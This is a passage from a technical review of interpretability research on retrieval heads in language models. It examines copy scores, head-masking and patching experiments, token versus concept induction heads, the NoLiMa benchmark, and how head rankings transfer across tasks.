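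The evidence on MuSiQue is weak. With reasoning, masking high-scoring heads lowers the score by about two points, but masking 50 random heads raises it by nearly three, so the loss could be noise. Without reasoning, masking random heads lowers the score more than masking high-scoring ones. These results are surprising for a dataset built around combining facts from several paragraphs, although the model's low scores leave little room to detect an effect.

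Wu and colleagues suggest that masking causes only small losses when the model answers without reasoning because it then relies mainly on knowledge stored in its weights. This is plausible for MMLU, where the model scores 57.0 and the score hardly changes under any masking. It doesn't fit GSM8K, whose answers depend on quantities given in the question. The model scores only 2.5 there without masking, so masking could hardly lower the score.

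The examples of failed reasoning also include different kinds of error. In one problem, Mishka buys three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. With the top 100 heads masked, the model shortens $22.50 to $22 and leaves out the shoes, which are both failures to use information in the question. But it also makes an arithmetic mistake, calculating 3 × $16.50 as $59.10 even though it copied the price correctly.

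*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a similar variety of failures after zeroing heads selected for their role in reasoning. Some answers mix in names and quantities from the worked examples in the prompt, which looks like retrieval from the wrong place. Others continue with reasoning-like text and never reach "The answer is". Both count as wrong, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the damage is to retrieval.

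Answer length also complicates the comparison. Suppose masking causes errors in 5% of the model's lookups in the prompt. An answer that needs one lookup fails 5% of the time, but one that needs a chain of ten fails about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), even though the heads matter equally at each step. Li and colleagues raise this concern about their own results on four visual reasoning benchmarks, where masking lowered scores by 24.3 points with direct answers and 38.8 with written-out reasoning. They suggest that reasoning may depend more on repeated retrieval, but also that longer answers may give masking more opportunities to cause errors.

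A counting experiment shows how much the damage from masking can build up. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the records scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens and then give the total. They masked the heads that attended most to the next record at each step, and compared the effect with that of masking random heads from the same layers.

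| Model | Heads masked | Rise in failures on the next record | Rise in failures on the final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Selected | 60 points | 100 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 10 points | 36.7 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Selected | 80 points | 100 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Random | 6.7 points | 56.7 points |

Masking random heads barely affects the next record but often makes the final count wrong, so failures on the next record are better evidence of what the selected heads do than wrong final counts are. Shan and colleagues didn't choose these heads by copy score, but the same reasoning applies to Wu and colleagues' results, which measure only final answers.

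### Whether the top heads are all the heads needed

The GSM8K results and the random controls are good evidence that heads with high copying scores matter when a model reasons in writing. But masking these heads can't show whether they are the only ones that matter. If a task needs heads A and B, masking A alone ruins performance, just as it would if the task needed only A. To show that no other heads matter, one would have to disable the other candidates and check that the model still solves the problems.

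The existing results suggest the list is incomplete. With the top 50 heads masked, Mistral still solves 22.1% of GSM8K problems, so other heads must supply at least some of the numbers. Masking random heads also reduces performance, so heads outside the high-scoring group contribute too, though perhaps to something other than retrieval.

The copy score uses attention only while the model generates its answer. Li and colleagues also masked the heads they studied while the model processed the prompt, and this did much more damage than masking them only during the answer. They infer that some retrieval happens while the model is still processing the document and the question. A head that retrieves information only at that stage could have a copy score of 0.

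Shan and colleagues' work suggests that a detection test that uses only one kind of answer might also miss heads that matter for another kind. In their models, some heads spread their attention over all the records at once when the model gave a count directly, whereas heads attended to one record after another when it reasoned in writing.

### Which heads are active at each step

Masking the top 20 or 50 heads throughout an answer assumes that the same heads perform retrieval at every step. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, from February 2026, examines this assumption by scoring heads at each step separately. A head scores 1 at a step if it passes the copy score's check, and 0 otherwise. In the table, active heads are those that score 1.

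The similarity between two sets of heads is their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The fixed sets contain the heads that rank highest on average.

| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at least once | Similarity to previous step | Similarity to fixed top 20 | Similarity to fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.124 |
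| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.180 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.061 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.061 |

The study's first claim is that the active heads change during generation, and the low similarity between neighbouring steps supports it. The size of the change is less certain, because a head's score drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the attention sink gets slightly more attention than the correct token, even if the head's output hardly changes.

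The reported similarities suggest that a fixed top 100 includes most active heads. The researchers argue the opposite, because similarity falls as the fixed set grows. But for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 12.97 active heads on average, the similarity would be only 12.97/100, or about 0.130, even if all of them were in the top 100. The reported value is 0.124, which implies that at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads are in the top 100 on average, provided that both averages cover the same steps. The same calculation gives coverage of at least 89% for Qwen3-8B and about 99% for the other three models.

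The reported entropy of head use, which is higher when more heads share the work, casts doubt on the 99% figure for Llama-2-13B. The entropy for that model is 4.90, but 100 heads could give at most 4.61, if all were used equally. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy is 3.82, which is compatible with a pool of 100 heads.

**Other heads can't replace the active ones at a given step.** To test this second claim, the researchers run the model normally at each step, note which heads are active and discard the token. They then mask those heads and generate the token again. For comparison, they mask the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of the fixed ranking or at random. On the needle test with Llama-3.1-8B, masking the active heads does far more damage than either alternative.

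The comparison somewhat favours the active heads. Both methods mask the same number of heads on average, but the step-by-step method masks more at steps where many are active, while the fixed-list method masks the same number at every step. Some heads on the fixed list are also idle at any given step, so masking them has little effect. The result still establishes that, at a given step, the model relies on the heads that are active.

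A further experiment tests whether other heads compensate for masked ones. With prompts of 5,000 tokens, the researchers mask up to $k$ active heads and count how many heads from the fixed top 20 become active in response. From $k = 5$ onwards, between 4.5 and 7 do so at the peak of an average run. Accuracy still falls from 1.0 to 0.0 by $k = 20$, so these heads do not compensate well enough. About 13 heads are normally active, so a limit of 20 masks all of them on most steps. The result is therefore evidence that the active heads are irreplaceable as a group, though any one of them might still be dispensable.

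The third claim is that the model's final hidden state, the vector that leaves the last layer, predicts later patterns of active heads. The researchers compare the hidden state with the pattern at the same or a later step using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of values from each that correlate most strongly. The highest correlation is 0.966 at the same step, 0.931 one step ahead and 0.915 two steps ahead. They also train a small neural network to identify the active heads from the hidden state, and it reaches F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

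The evidence is too weak to call this an internal planning mechanism, as the researchers do. The small network works only on the same step, after the heads have contributed their outputs to the hidden state, so it recovers what has just happened. The correlations with later steps could arise because every answer has the same form. A state that encodes "partway through the magic word" would predict the next few steps without any plan for which heads to use. A better test would be to change the hidden state and observe whether later heads change.

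### What a fixed ranking can miss

The researchers repeat their tests on HotpotQA, another dataset that requires combining facts. They score each head by the share of its attention that goes to the supporting facts, rather than by copying, and leave out the first tokens of the prompt and the most recent text. The active heads again vary between steps, and masking them again does the most damage. This extends the claims beyond recitation, though with a different score.

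They then compare fixed and changing lists in a practical setting. The model normally can't see the document, and when it seems to need information, five heads select the passages to reveal. In Llama-3.1-8B, F1 is 0.559 when a trained network picks the heads at each step and 0.510 when the five heads are fixed. The fixed five do better in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.539 to 0.499, and in the other three models the changing list gains less than 0.02. With 10 or 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, every method, including random selection, scores between 0.37 and 0.40. Tracking the active heads can help, but the benefit is neither large nor consistent.

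The length of the list matters a lot when heads are ranked by their average scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed top 100 seems to contain nearly all the heads that copy at any step of a needle test, but a similarity of 0.35 means that a top 20 omits about a third of them. Masking only 20 heads could therefore leave enough others to recover part of the answer, which may partly explain why Llama-2-7B-80K still scores 63.6 in Wu and colleagues' test.

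Averaging also favours heads that copy often over heads that matter at a few particular steps. A head that is active for one token in fifty will rank low, even if the model can't write that token correctly without it. Activation frequency helps only a little, because it counts the tests in which a head was active without showing which tokens depended on it.

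## Why paraphrase and reasoning can escape the copy score

Even without averaging, a useful head can score low because the information it fetches may never appear in the answer as a matching token. The examples below are invented unless a source is cited. Each one treats every word as one token and gives the head's score on that example's prompt alone.

### Answers in different words

Suppose the needle is "The ferry departed at dawn". The model is asked when the ferry left and outputs "It left at sunrise". One head attends to "departed" as the model outputs "left", and to "dawn" as it outputs "sunrise". The head attends to the right word both times but scores 0/5, because the model outputs neither word verbatim. The most any head could score here is 1/5, for attending to "at" as the model outputs "at".

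Smaller differences have the same effect. "Departs" and "departed" are different tokens, and "dawn" in the middle of a sentence is usually a different token from "Dawn" at the start of an answer. If the model replies with the single word "Dawn", most readers would say it quoted the needle, but every head scores 0.

If the question is in French, the model might answer "À l'aube", and again no head can score. But names and numbers usually look the same in both languages, so with the needle "Marie left in 1987", a French answer could still contain two of the four tokens. A multilingual test whose answers are mostly names would hide much of this problem.

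### Answers the model has to work out

If the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower", adapted from an example by Gema and colleagues, and the question is which character has been to Paris, the answer is "Yuki", but finding it depends on knowing where the tower is. A head could attend to "Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", because "Tower" comes after the name and the vector at that position may already hold information about who lives there. That head would score 0/7. A second head, which attends to "Yuki" as the model writes "Yuki", would score 1/7, or 0.14. The score can detect the head that copies the name, but not the one that connects the tower with the question. If the question is instead which country Yuki lives in, no head can score, because the answer, "France", is not in the needle.

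Some questions need an intermediate result. Suppose the relevant passage is "Anna's brother is Tom. Tom works in Oslo." and the question is where Anna's brother works. When the model answers "Oslo", a head that attends to "Oslo" in the passage scores 1/8. Another head probably retrieved "Tom" first, but it can't score for that because the model never writes "Tom". The same head can score if the prompt asks for written-out reasoning and the model states that Anna's brother is Tom, so its copy score depends on the wording of the prompt.

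### Information that arrives early or from several tokens

Retrieval that happens before the answer begins doesn't count toward the score either. Suppose the needle is "The vault code is 7291" and the prompt ends with "What is the vault code?" While the model processes the word "code" in the question, one head attends to "7291" and adds the number to the vector at that position. When the answer begins, a later head retrieves the number from that vector. Both heads score 0/5 even though the answer is correct, because the first attends to the needle too early and the second never attends to it.

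Li and colleagues' masking results suggest that such early retrieval happens. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) scores heads on attention from the question's tokens to the relevant documents, so calculating the score doesn't require an answer.

A head can also attend to the right phrase without attending most to the right word in it. If it gives a weight of 0.12 to each word of "old railway station" and 0.15 to the attention sink, it scores 0 for the phrase, even though more than a third of its attention is on the answer.

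### Matching tokens that add little to the answer

The score ignores the output-value part, so the reverse error can also occur, where a head scores highly but contributes almost nothing. For example, a head that attends to "Yuki" as the model writes "Yuki" might pass on only that the word is a name, which would raise the logits of all names alike.

Gema and colleagues give an example of two heads that both read "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One has an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the other has a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3. They say attention-based methods select the first head. A method that adds up a head's attention on the needle would do so, but the copy score would select neither, because "Eiffel Tower" doesn't match "Yuki". The copy score selects a head that adds little to the answer's logit only when the head reads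 the matching token itself and fails to pass it on.

### Missing an act or missing a head

All these cases follow from the score's definition. They show that a head gets no credit for certain things it does, but heads that do these things may still rank near the top.

Suppose a head that reads "dawn" raises the logits of "dawn", "sunrise" and "daybreak" together, and other parts of the model determine which word it outputs. This head could score close to 1 on a recitation test and would score 0 on the ferry question, even though it does the same thing in both. Scoring heads on recitation would then be an easy and reliable way to find the heads that paraphrase, but it would miss them if separate heads handle paraphrase.

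Zhang and colleagues write only that the copy score is "potentially missing" heads involved in paraphrase or reasoning. Gema and colleagues claim that existing detectors miss non-literal heads by construction. This claim is too strong, because a non-literal head can still rank highly if it copies on other prompts. Whether different heads handle copying and non-literal work is an empirical question.

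### The evidence that copying heads also paraphrase

Wu and colleagues anticipate the objection in the 2025 version of their paper. They detect heads by copying, but report that the same heads are active during paraphrase, question answering and written-out reasoning.

The evidence for the last two comes from the masking experiments on news questions, GSM8K, MMLU and MuSiQue. It supports the view that these heads matter outside the needle test, but most of what the model needs for those tasks could still be copying. The experiment closest to testing an unwritten first hop is MuSiQue without written reasoning, where masking the top heads did no more harm than masking random ones.

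The evidence on paraphrase itself is two worked examples in an appendix, which also has two on question answering. Each example compares what the model outputs when the top 100 heads are masked and when 100 random heads are masked. There is no average score over a set of paraphrases, and no measurement of how active the heads were while the model paraphrased.

In one example, the model has to paraphrase a sentence about the clear waters of Virelia's Crescent Lake. With random heads masked, it replaces "crystal-clear" with "limpid" and makes a few similar changes, but with the top heads masked, it describes a waterfall at "Vire's Crest". The example doesn't strongly support the claim, because 18 of the 24 words in the successful paraphrase also appear in the original. A model that had lost only the ability to copy would therefore fail this task too.

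The other example may even suggest the opposite. The original sentence is about the Whispering Forest of Lunthera, its murmuring trees and an ancient legend. With the top heads masked, the model misspells the name and gets the details wrong, but it writes about the "Lunthara Woods" instead of the forest, "murmurous shapes" instead of murmuring trees, and tales and historical memory instead of a legend. Some of the meaning seems to have survived without the copying heads. One garbled sentence can't establish that, and masking a tenth of the model's heads could garble its output in many ways, but the example fits the results of a much larger experiment.

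### Token heads and concept heads

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models have two routes for copying. Token induction heads fetch the next token, while concept induction heads fetch a whole word or name, however many tokens it has. Research on reading inspired this proposal. In that research, one patient with a brain injury read CANARY as "parrot". He could reach the word's meaning but not its sound or spelling.

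To separate the two kinds of head, they use activation patching. The clean prompt contains some random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Then the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w". In the corrupted prompt, different random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is nothing to copy from. The researchers take one head's output at the position just before the second "w" in the clean run and put it into the corrupted run. A head that fetches only the next token should help with "w". If the patch also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably fetched the word as a unit. The concept copying score is the average rise over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and phrases:

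$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\Big)$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the word. The token copying score works the same way, but with random tokens in place of the word, and it measures the rise for the very next token.

A head might raise the probability of "ax" simply because it copies several tokens at a time, whatever they are. To check, the researchers measured the same rise for the second of two random tokens. In all four models tested, the largest effect for random tokens was at most a third as large as for real words.

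The two rankings have few top heads in common. The scores are negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. However, the top concept head in Llama-2-7B raises the probability of the second token by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the next head by about a tenth of that. With individual effects this tiny, the rankings would mean little without the confirmation that came from disabling the heads in groups.

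For these ablations, the model sees a numbered list of ten words and then completes a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Feucht and colleagues used mean ablation and tested 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7B, the pattern was clear:

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
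| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Each ablation breaks something that the other leaves intact, so general damage to the model cannot explain either result. Together, the two results are much better evidence for separate heads than finding that removing one set of heads hurts one task.

### What this means for copy-scored heads

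Feucht and colleagues didn't use Wu and colleagues' copy score, but their results bear on it indirectly because they show where heads attend. Token heads tend to attend to the token the model is about to write, which is what the copy score measures, while concept heads tend to attend to the end of a word. When Llama-2-7B is about to write "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its concept heads already attend to "ane". A head that keeps attending there can match only the last of the three tokens, although it may be carrying the whole word from the start.

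The copy score is thus likely to favour token heads even on ordinary English, which the model can copy by either route. But it is then unclear why masking copy-scored heads ruins performance on the needle test, when ablating token heads barely affected English copying. The difference in tasks could explain this, since a list of ten words is much easier to find than one sentence among thousands of tokens. Another possible reason is that Wu and colleagues masked heads outright rather than replacing their outputs with averages. Some copy-scored heads may also serve both routes.

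In Llama-2-7B, head 2 in layer 11 has the third-highest token copying score, but it also attends a fair amount to the ends of words. A head with the same layer and head numbers ranks seventh in Wu and colleagues' plot of the strongest heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, a descendant of Llama-2-7B. If both papers number layers and heads the same way, one of the heads with the highest copy scores also seems to do some of the reading that concept heads do. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may just copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

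They also asked models to copy whole sentences after ablating the top 32 token heads. Llama-2-7B paraphrased a long literary sentence, dropping an aside and changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", but kept most of the content. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. These are again selected examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because ablating more stopped the copying altogether. Pythia's paraphrases were poor, and the models other than Llama-3-8B rewrote the code incorrectly. But unlike Wu and colleagues' examples, these are supported by the list tasks.

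In a last experiment, the researchers recorded the concept heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted outputs determined the meaning but not the language. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads. A head would need to supply this kind of information for the model to answer in words other than the needle's. Other heads, called function vector heads, carry the task, and in some language pairs inserting their outputs changed the language while the meaning stayed the same. Ablating these heads also ruins translation, so a head that matters for a paraphrase may not have retrieved anything from the passage.

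The division between token heads and concept heads isn't always clear. In Pythia, ablating token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, though they note that Pythia had far less training than the other models. In OLMo, ablating concept heads harms nonsense copying. The contrast is weaker for single-token words, and every model has a few heads that rank in the top 64 for both types. Some of OLMo's strongest concept heads also had high token copying scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop out of token heads.

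Wu and colleagues' reply is therefore partly right, since some heads plausibly serve both copying and paraphrase. But in three of the four models, heads that matter little for verbatim copying matter a great deal for synonyms and translation, and ranking heads by copying would place many of them too low. The evidence comes from single words in short prompts, so it is less informative about inferences that combine several facts.

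### NoLiMa, a needle test without matching words

An ordinary needle test also helps the model by using the phrase "the best thing to do in San Francisco" in both the question and the needle, which lets a head find the needle by matching words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, built a benchmark that removes this help.

A typical needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The two sentences share almost no words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version adds a step by asking about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden. The researchers scored the word overlap between questions and relevant text from 0 to 1, and found 0.905 for the original needle test and 0.069 for NoLiMa.

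They also reversed the order of some needles, so that the opera house comes first and Yuki second. A model processes text from left to right, so in this version the vectors for "Semper Opera House" can't contain the name. A head that finds the landmark can't retrieve the name from them, and the model has to reach it in some other way. The reversed needles were harder.

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. Most did well on prompts shorter than 1,000 tokens, which shows that they could recall the facts and make the inference. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half as high as they had on short prompts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and GPT-4.1, which was added later, fell from 97.0% to 79.8%. The difficulty largely disappeared when the question repeated the needle's words. Scores fell further when an irrelevant sentence contained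 the question's keyword.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports more recent measurements on two small models, together with a more conventional question-answering task called QA-1:

| Model | Test | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
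| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

The two tests differ in more than word overlap, so the contrast is only suggestive. The same paper's method, which adjusts the model's position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens from 17.2 to 29.1. This kind of encoding affects only the attention weights, so at least part of the failure probably comes from which tokens the heads attend to. All the models in these comparisons are more than a year old, so their scores don't establish the limit of what the strongest models can do in late 2026.

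NoLiMa removes the word overlap between the question and the needle, so the model has to search non-literally, but it can still copy the answer from the needle. Gema and colleagues describe NoLiMa as a test whose answer may share no words with the needle, but the answer "Yuki" appears in the needle.

The copy score can therefore still credit heads on NoLiMa, but only for copying the name. The Dresden needle has nine words, so if each is one token, a head that copies the name in every test scores 1/9, or 0.11. To exceed Wu and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, it would have to copy the name in more than 90% of tests. Ranking the heads avoids the need for a threshold, but the ranking still reflects only how well they copy the name. A head that links the opera house to Dresden scores 0 for that link, as it would on an ordinary needle test.

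## Whether the same heads score highly across tasks and domains

A head's copy score depends on the prompts used to calculate it, called the detection data. Wu and colleagues used needle tests, so anyone who applies their list of heads to contracts or medical records assumes that roughly the same heads matter there. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025), the paper usually cited against this assumption, has more mixed results than those citations suggest, and how one reads them depends on what "transfer" means.

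### Three meanings of transfer

Suppose researchers rank heads on a needle test and want to know whether the ranking carries over to questions about annual reports. They could score the heads again on the reports and check whether the same ones score highest (score overlap). They could disable the needle-test heads and measure how many more questions the model gets wrong (cross-task ablation). Or they could use the needle-test heads on the reports, for example by selecting the important pages based on where those heads attend (reuse).

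These checks can give different results. Two tasks may have the same top heads, but the model may still be able to do one of them after those heads are ablated because other heads take over. Ablating one task's top heads may also make the model fail at another task with quite different top heads, if the ablated heads do something that the second task needs but its score doesn't detect. A head that reliably attends to the right page is useful for selecting pages even if the model answers just as well without it.

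Wu and colleagues' masking experiments on news questions, maths and MuSiQue were cross-task ablations. Zhao and colleagues mainly measured score overlap.

### Zhao and colleagues' tasks and scores

The study's main subject is how to train models for longer prompts. Real long documents with labelled answers are expensive, so developers often train on artificial ones. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know why some artificial data works better than other data. They took two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on every dataset, updating only the attention heads. This extended the models' context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. There were three tasks:

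- MDQA gives the model many paragraphs, one of which answers a question such as the name of Don Quixote's horse.
- MuSiQue, in the version used here, needs a chain of three facts from different documents.
- SummHay Citation gives the model ten documents and a statement. The model has to output the numbers of the two documents that support the statement, for example "[24][27]". The supporting passages, called insights, may paraphrase the statement heavily.

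Zhao and colleagues changed both the copy score and the cutoff for calling a head a retrieval head. They divide by the length of the answer instead of the whole needle, so a head that copies only "Rocinante" from a long sentence gets the maximum score. They count any head with a positive score as a retrieval head, whereas Wu and colleagues required more than 0.1. Each score is an average over a held-out tenth of the data, which is 140 examples for MDQA but only 40 for each of the other tasks, where a single match in 40 examples is enough for a head to count.

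For citations, they use two scores. One is the copy score for the document numbers. The other, the insight score, is a yes-or-no measure for each example:

$$S_h = \mathbf{1}\big[\,|G_h \cap f^*| > 0\,\big]$$

Here $f^*$ is the text of the relevant insights and $G_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ retrieves while the model writes its answer. Elsewhere in the paper, $G_h$ contains only tokens that match the output. That can't be the intended meaning here, because the output consists of document numbers and the insights are ordinary prose. A head presumably scores 1 if its largest attention weight falls on the insight text at any step, in which case the score doesn't measure copying.

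### Cosine similarity

To compare two tasks, Zhao and colleagues list the scores of all the heads in the same order for each task and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_h a_h b_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h a_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h b_h^2}}$$

Scores are never negative, so the result lies between 0, when no head scores on both tasks, and 1, when the two lists are proportional. Here is an invented model with four heads:

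| Task | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Cosine similarity to task A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Task D has a perfect similarity to task A, even though its heads copy only a tenth as much, because the measure does not depend on overall strength. It depends mostly on the highest scores. If one head scores 0.9 on both of two tasks, and three other heads score 0.1 on each task, with no overlap between the two sets of three, the similarity is 0.96 even though the tasks share only one head out of seven. A high value therefore means that the strongest heads are the same, but not necessarily the weaker ones.

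### High similarity between the question-answering tasks

The similarities for the models trained on real data are:

| Comparison | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MDQA and MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MDQA and citation numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MuSiQue and citation numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MDQA and insights | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| MuSiQue and insights | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Citation numbers and insights | 0.08 | 0.07 |

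The two question-answering tasks use largely the same strong heads, even though one needs a single fact and the other, MuSiQue, needs three. This is less surprising given that the score covers only the final answer and so leaves out MuSiQue's first two steps. The similarity of 0.84 is good evidence that the last step works the same way in both tasks, but not that the same heads carry out the earlier steps.

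Copying a document number is still verbatim copying, but the similarity falls. It falls a lot in Llama but stays around 0.7 in Mistral. A plausible reason is that the model has to find the number at the top of the document, which may be hundreds of tokens away from the passage that supports the statement, whereas an ordinary answer is usually inside that passage.

The insight heads are the most different, but they are still somewhat related to the others. In Llama, 157 heads have a positive score on MDQA and 48 have a positive insight score. If these heads were chosen at random from the model's 1,024, the similarity between the two sets of scores would average at most 0.08. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.08 to 0.12 for the other comparisons between insight heads and question answering. The measured similarities are all higher, at 0.15 to 0.28.

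The lowest values in the table, 0.07 and 0.08, compare two scores on the same task, from the same documents and the same fine-tuned model, so a difference in domain can't explain them. The insight score identifies heads that find the relevant passage, and the copy score identifies heads that write out the number. The insight heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the copying heads are mostly in the last two-thirds of the model. This is roughly the order the model would need to find a passage before writing the answer.

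### Real and synthetic versions of the same task

Zhao and colleagues also built artificial versions of each task, which separate the kind of text from the kind of task better than the comparison above does. The relevant facts used either real names or meaningless four-character codes, and the surrounding text was either varied prose or a few repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." For the citation task, they simplified the insights instead of replacing names. They also added a symbolic version with no natural language. For MuSiQue, this is a chain of dictionary lookups, where the value in one dictionary gives the name of the next.

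The similarity between a real task and its artificial versions was above 0.66, except for the symbolic versions of MuSiQue and the citation task. Most of the strong heads therefore stayed the same when every name was replaced with a code and every paragraph with filler. The symbolic version of MDQA, which was also above 0.66, is a simple dictionary lookup. It is the closest of these comparisons to program code because the dictionaries look like program data, but they contain no functions or control flow.

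For MuSiQue, the appendix gives the number of heads with a positive score in each Llama model, along with the F1 score on the real task:

| Training data | Scoring heads | Share of the 129 real-data heads | F1 on real MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 129 | 100% | 0.45 |
| Real names, repeated filler | 112 | 66% | 0.41 |
| Real names, varied text | 94 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Codes, repeated filler | 74 | 47% | 0.34 |
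| Purely symbolic | 100 | 67% | 0.32 |
| Real, but few types of question | 55 | 41% | 0.32 |
| Codes, varied text | 67 | 45% | 0.29 |

The main text of the paper contrasts 129, 112 and 74 heads, and attributes the 74 to symbolic data. According to the appendix, the 74 come from the version with codes and repeated filler, and the purely symbolic version has 100. This correction weakens the case that poor training data produces fewer heads. Symbolic training recovers as many of the real-data heads as the best artificial dataset does, but its F1 is nine points lower.

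Most of the heads identified using artificial data are also identified using real data. The 129 heads from real data include 76% of the 112 heads and 82% of the 74 heads from artificial data.

### How well head overlap predicts performance

Zhao and colleagues correlate the share of real-data heads that a model recovers with the model's F1 on the real task, across the datasets for each task. For Llama, the Spearman correlations are 0.75 on MuSiQue, 1.00 on citations and 0.22 on MDQA. For Mistral, they are 0.40, 0.82 and 0.16.

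The correlations for Llama on MuSiQue and MDQA match the appendix only if the model trained on real data is included. That model recovers 100% of its own heads by definition and has the highest F1, so it always raises the correlation. Without it, the correlation is 0.60 on MuSiQue and about −0.12 on MDQA. The correlation on citations is still 1.00, but only five datasets remain.

On MDQA, recovering more of the real-data heads does not always go with a higher F1. A model trained only on real "who" questions recovers 63% of those heads, the lowest share of any version, but its F1 is 0.65. A model trained on coded names with varied text recovers 80% of them but has an F1 of only 0.49.

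The share of heads recovered is also a poor measure when the lists differ greatly in length. On citations, one artificial dataset gives Mistral 497 heads with a positive score, compared with 91 for real data. The longer list contains 86% of the 91, but it includes almost half of all the heads in the model, so a random list of the same length would contain almost half of the 91. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compare the cosine similarity of the scores with F1, and report a strong relationship. Performance is low when similarity is low, but models with equal similarity can perform very differently.

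### Patching heads from a better model

To find out why models with the right heads can still do badly, Zhao and colleagues used activation patching between models. They took the outputs of selected heads from the model trained on real data and inserted them into a model trained on artificial data, at every position in the prompt but not in the answer. They compared three equal-sized sets of heads: those with a positive score in both models (shared heads), those with a positive score only in the model trained on real data (missing heads), and random heads.

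In one case, patching the shared heads raised the F1 of the Llama model trained on symbolic MDQA data from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching the missing heads gave 0.43, and patching random heads gave 0.50. This model already used the relevant heads, but they contributed much less than they could have. Zhao and colleagues conclude that having the right retrieval heads is necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

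The other results are less consistent. Across all 17 Llama comparisons, patching the shared heads gave the best of the three results in 11 and tied for best in one. On MuSiQue, patching the missing heads did best in three of six comparisons. On one MDQA dataset, patching random heads did best, scoring 0.70 against 0.51 for the shared heads. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with all modules fine-tuned, patching the missing heads did best in seven settings and patching the shared heads did best in six, counting ties.

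The claim that the heads are "not sufficient" is well supported, since several models recover most of the real-data heads and still perform badly. A head's output depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, so patching it also brings in the better model's earlier processing, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is part of the explanation. The patching results therefore don't show that the heads themselves were poorly trained. The experiment also patches the heads while the model reads the prompt, whereas their scores measure what they do while it writes the answer.

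The evidence that these heads are "necessary" is weaker. Masking the top heads on each task hurt performance more than masking random ones, so the heads matter as a group. But a model doesn't need all of them, since the MDQA model trained on "who" questions lacks more than a third of the real-data heads and still outperforms every artificial version.

### Does the study show poor transfer between domains?

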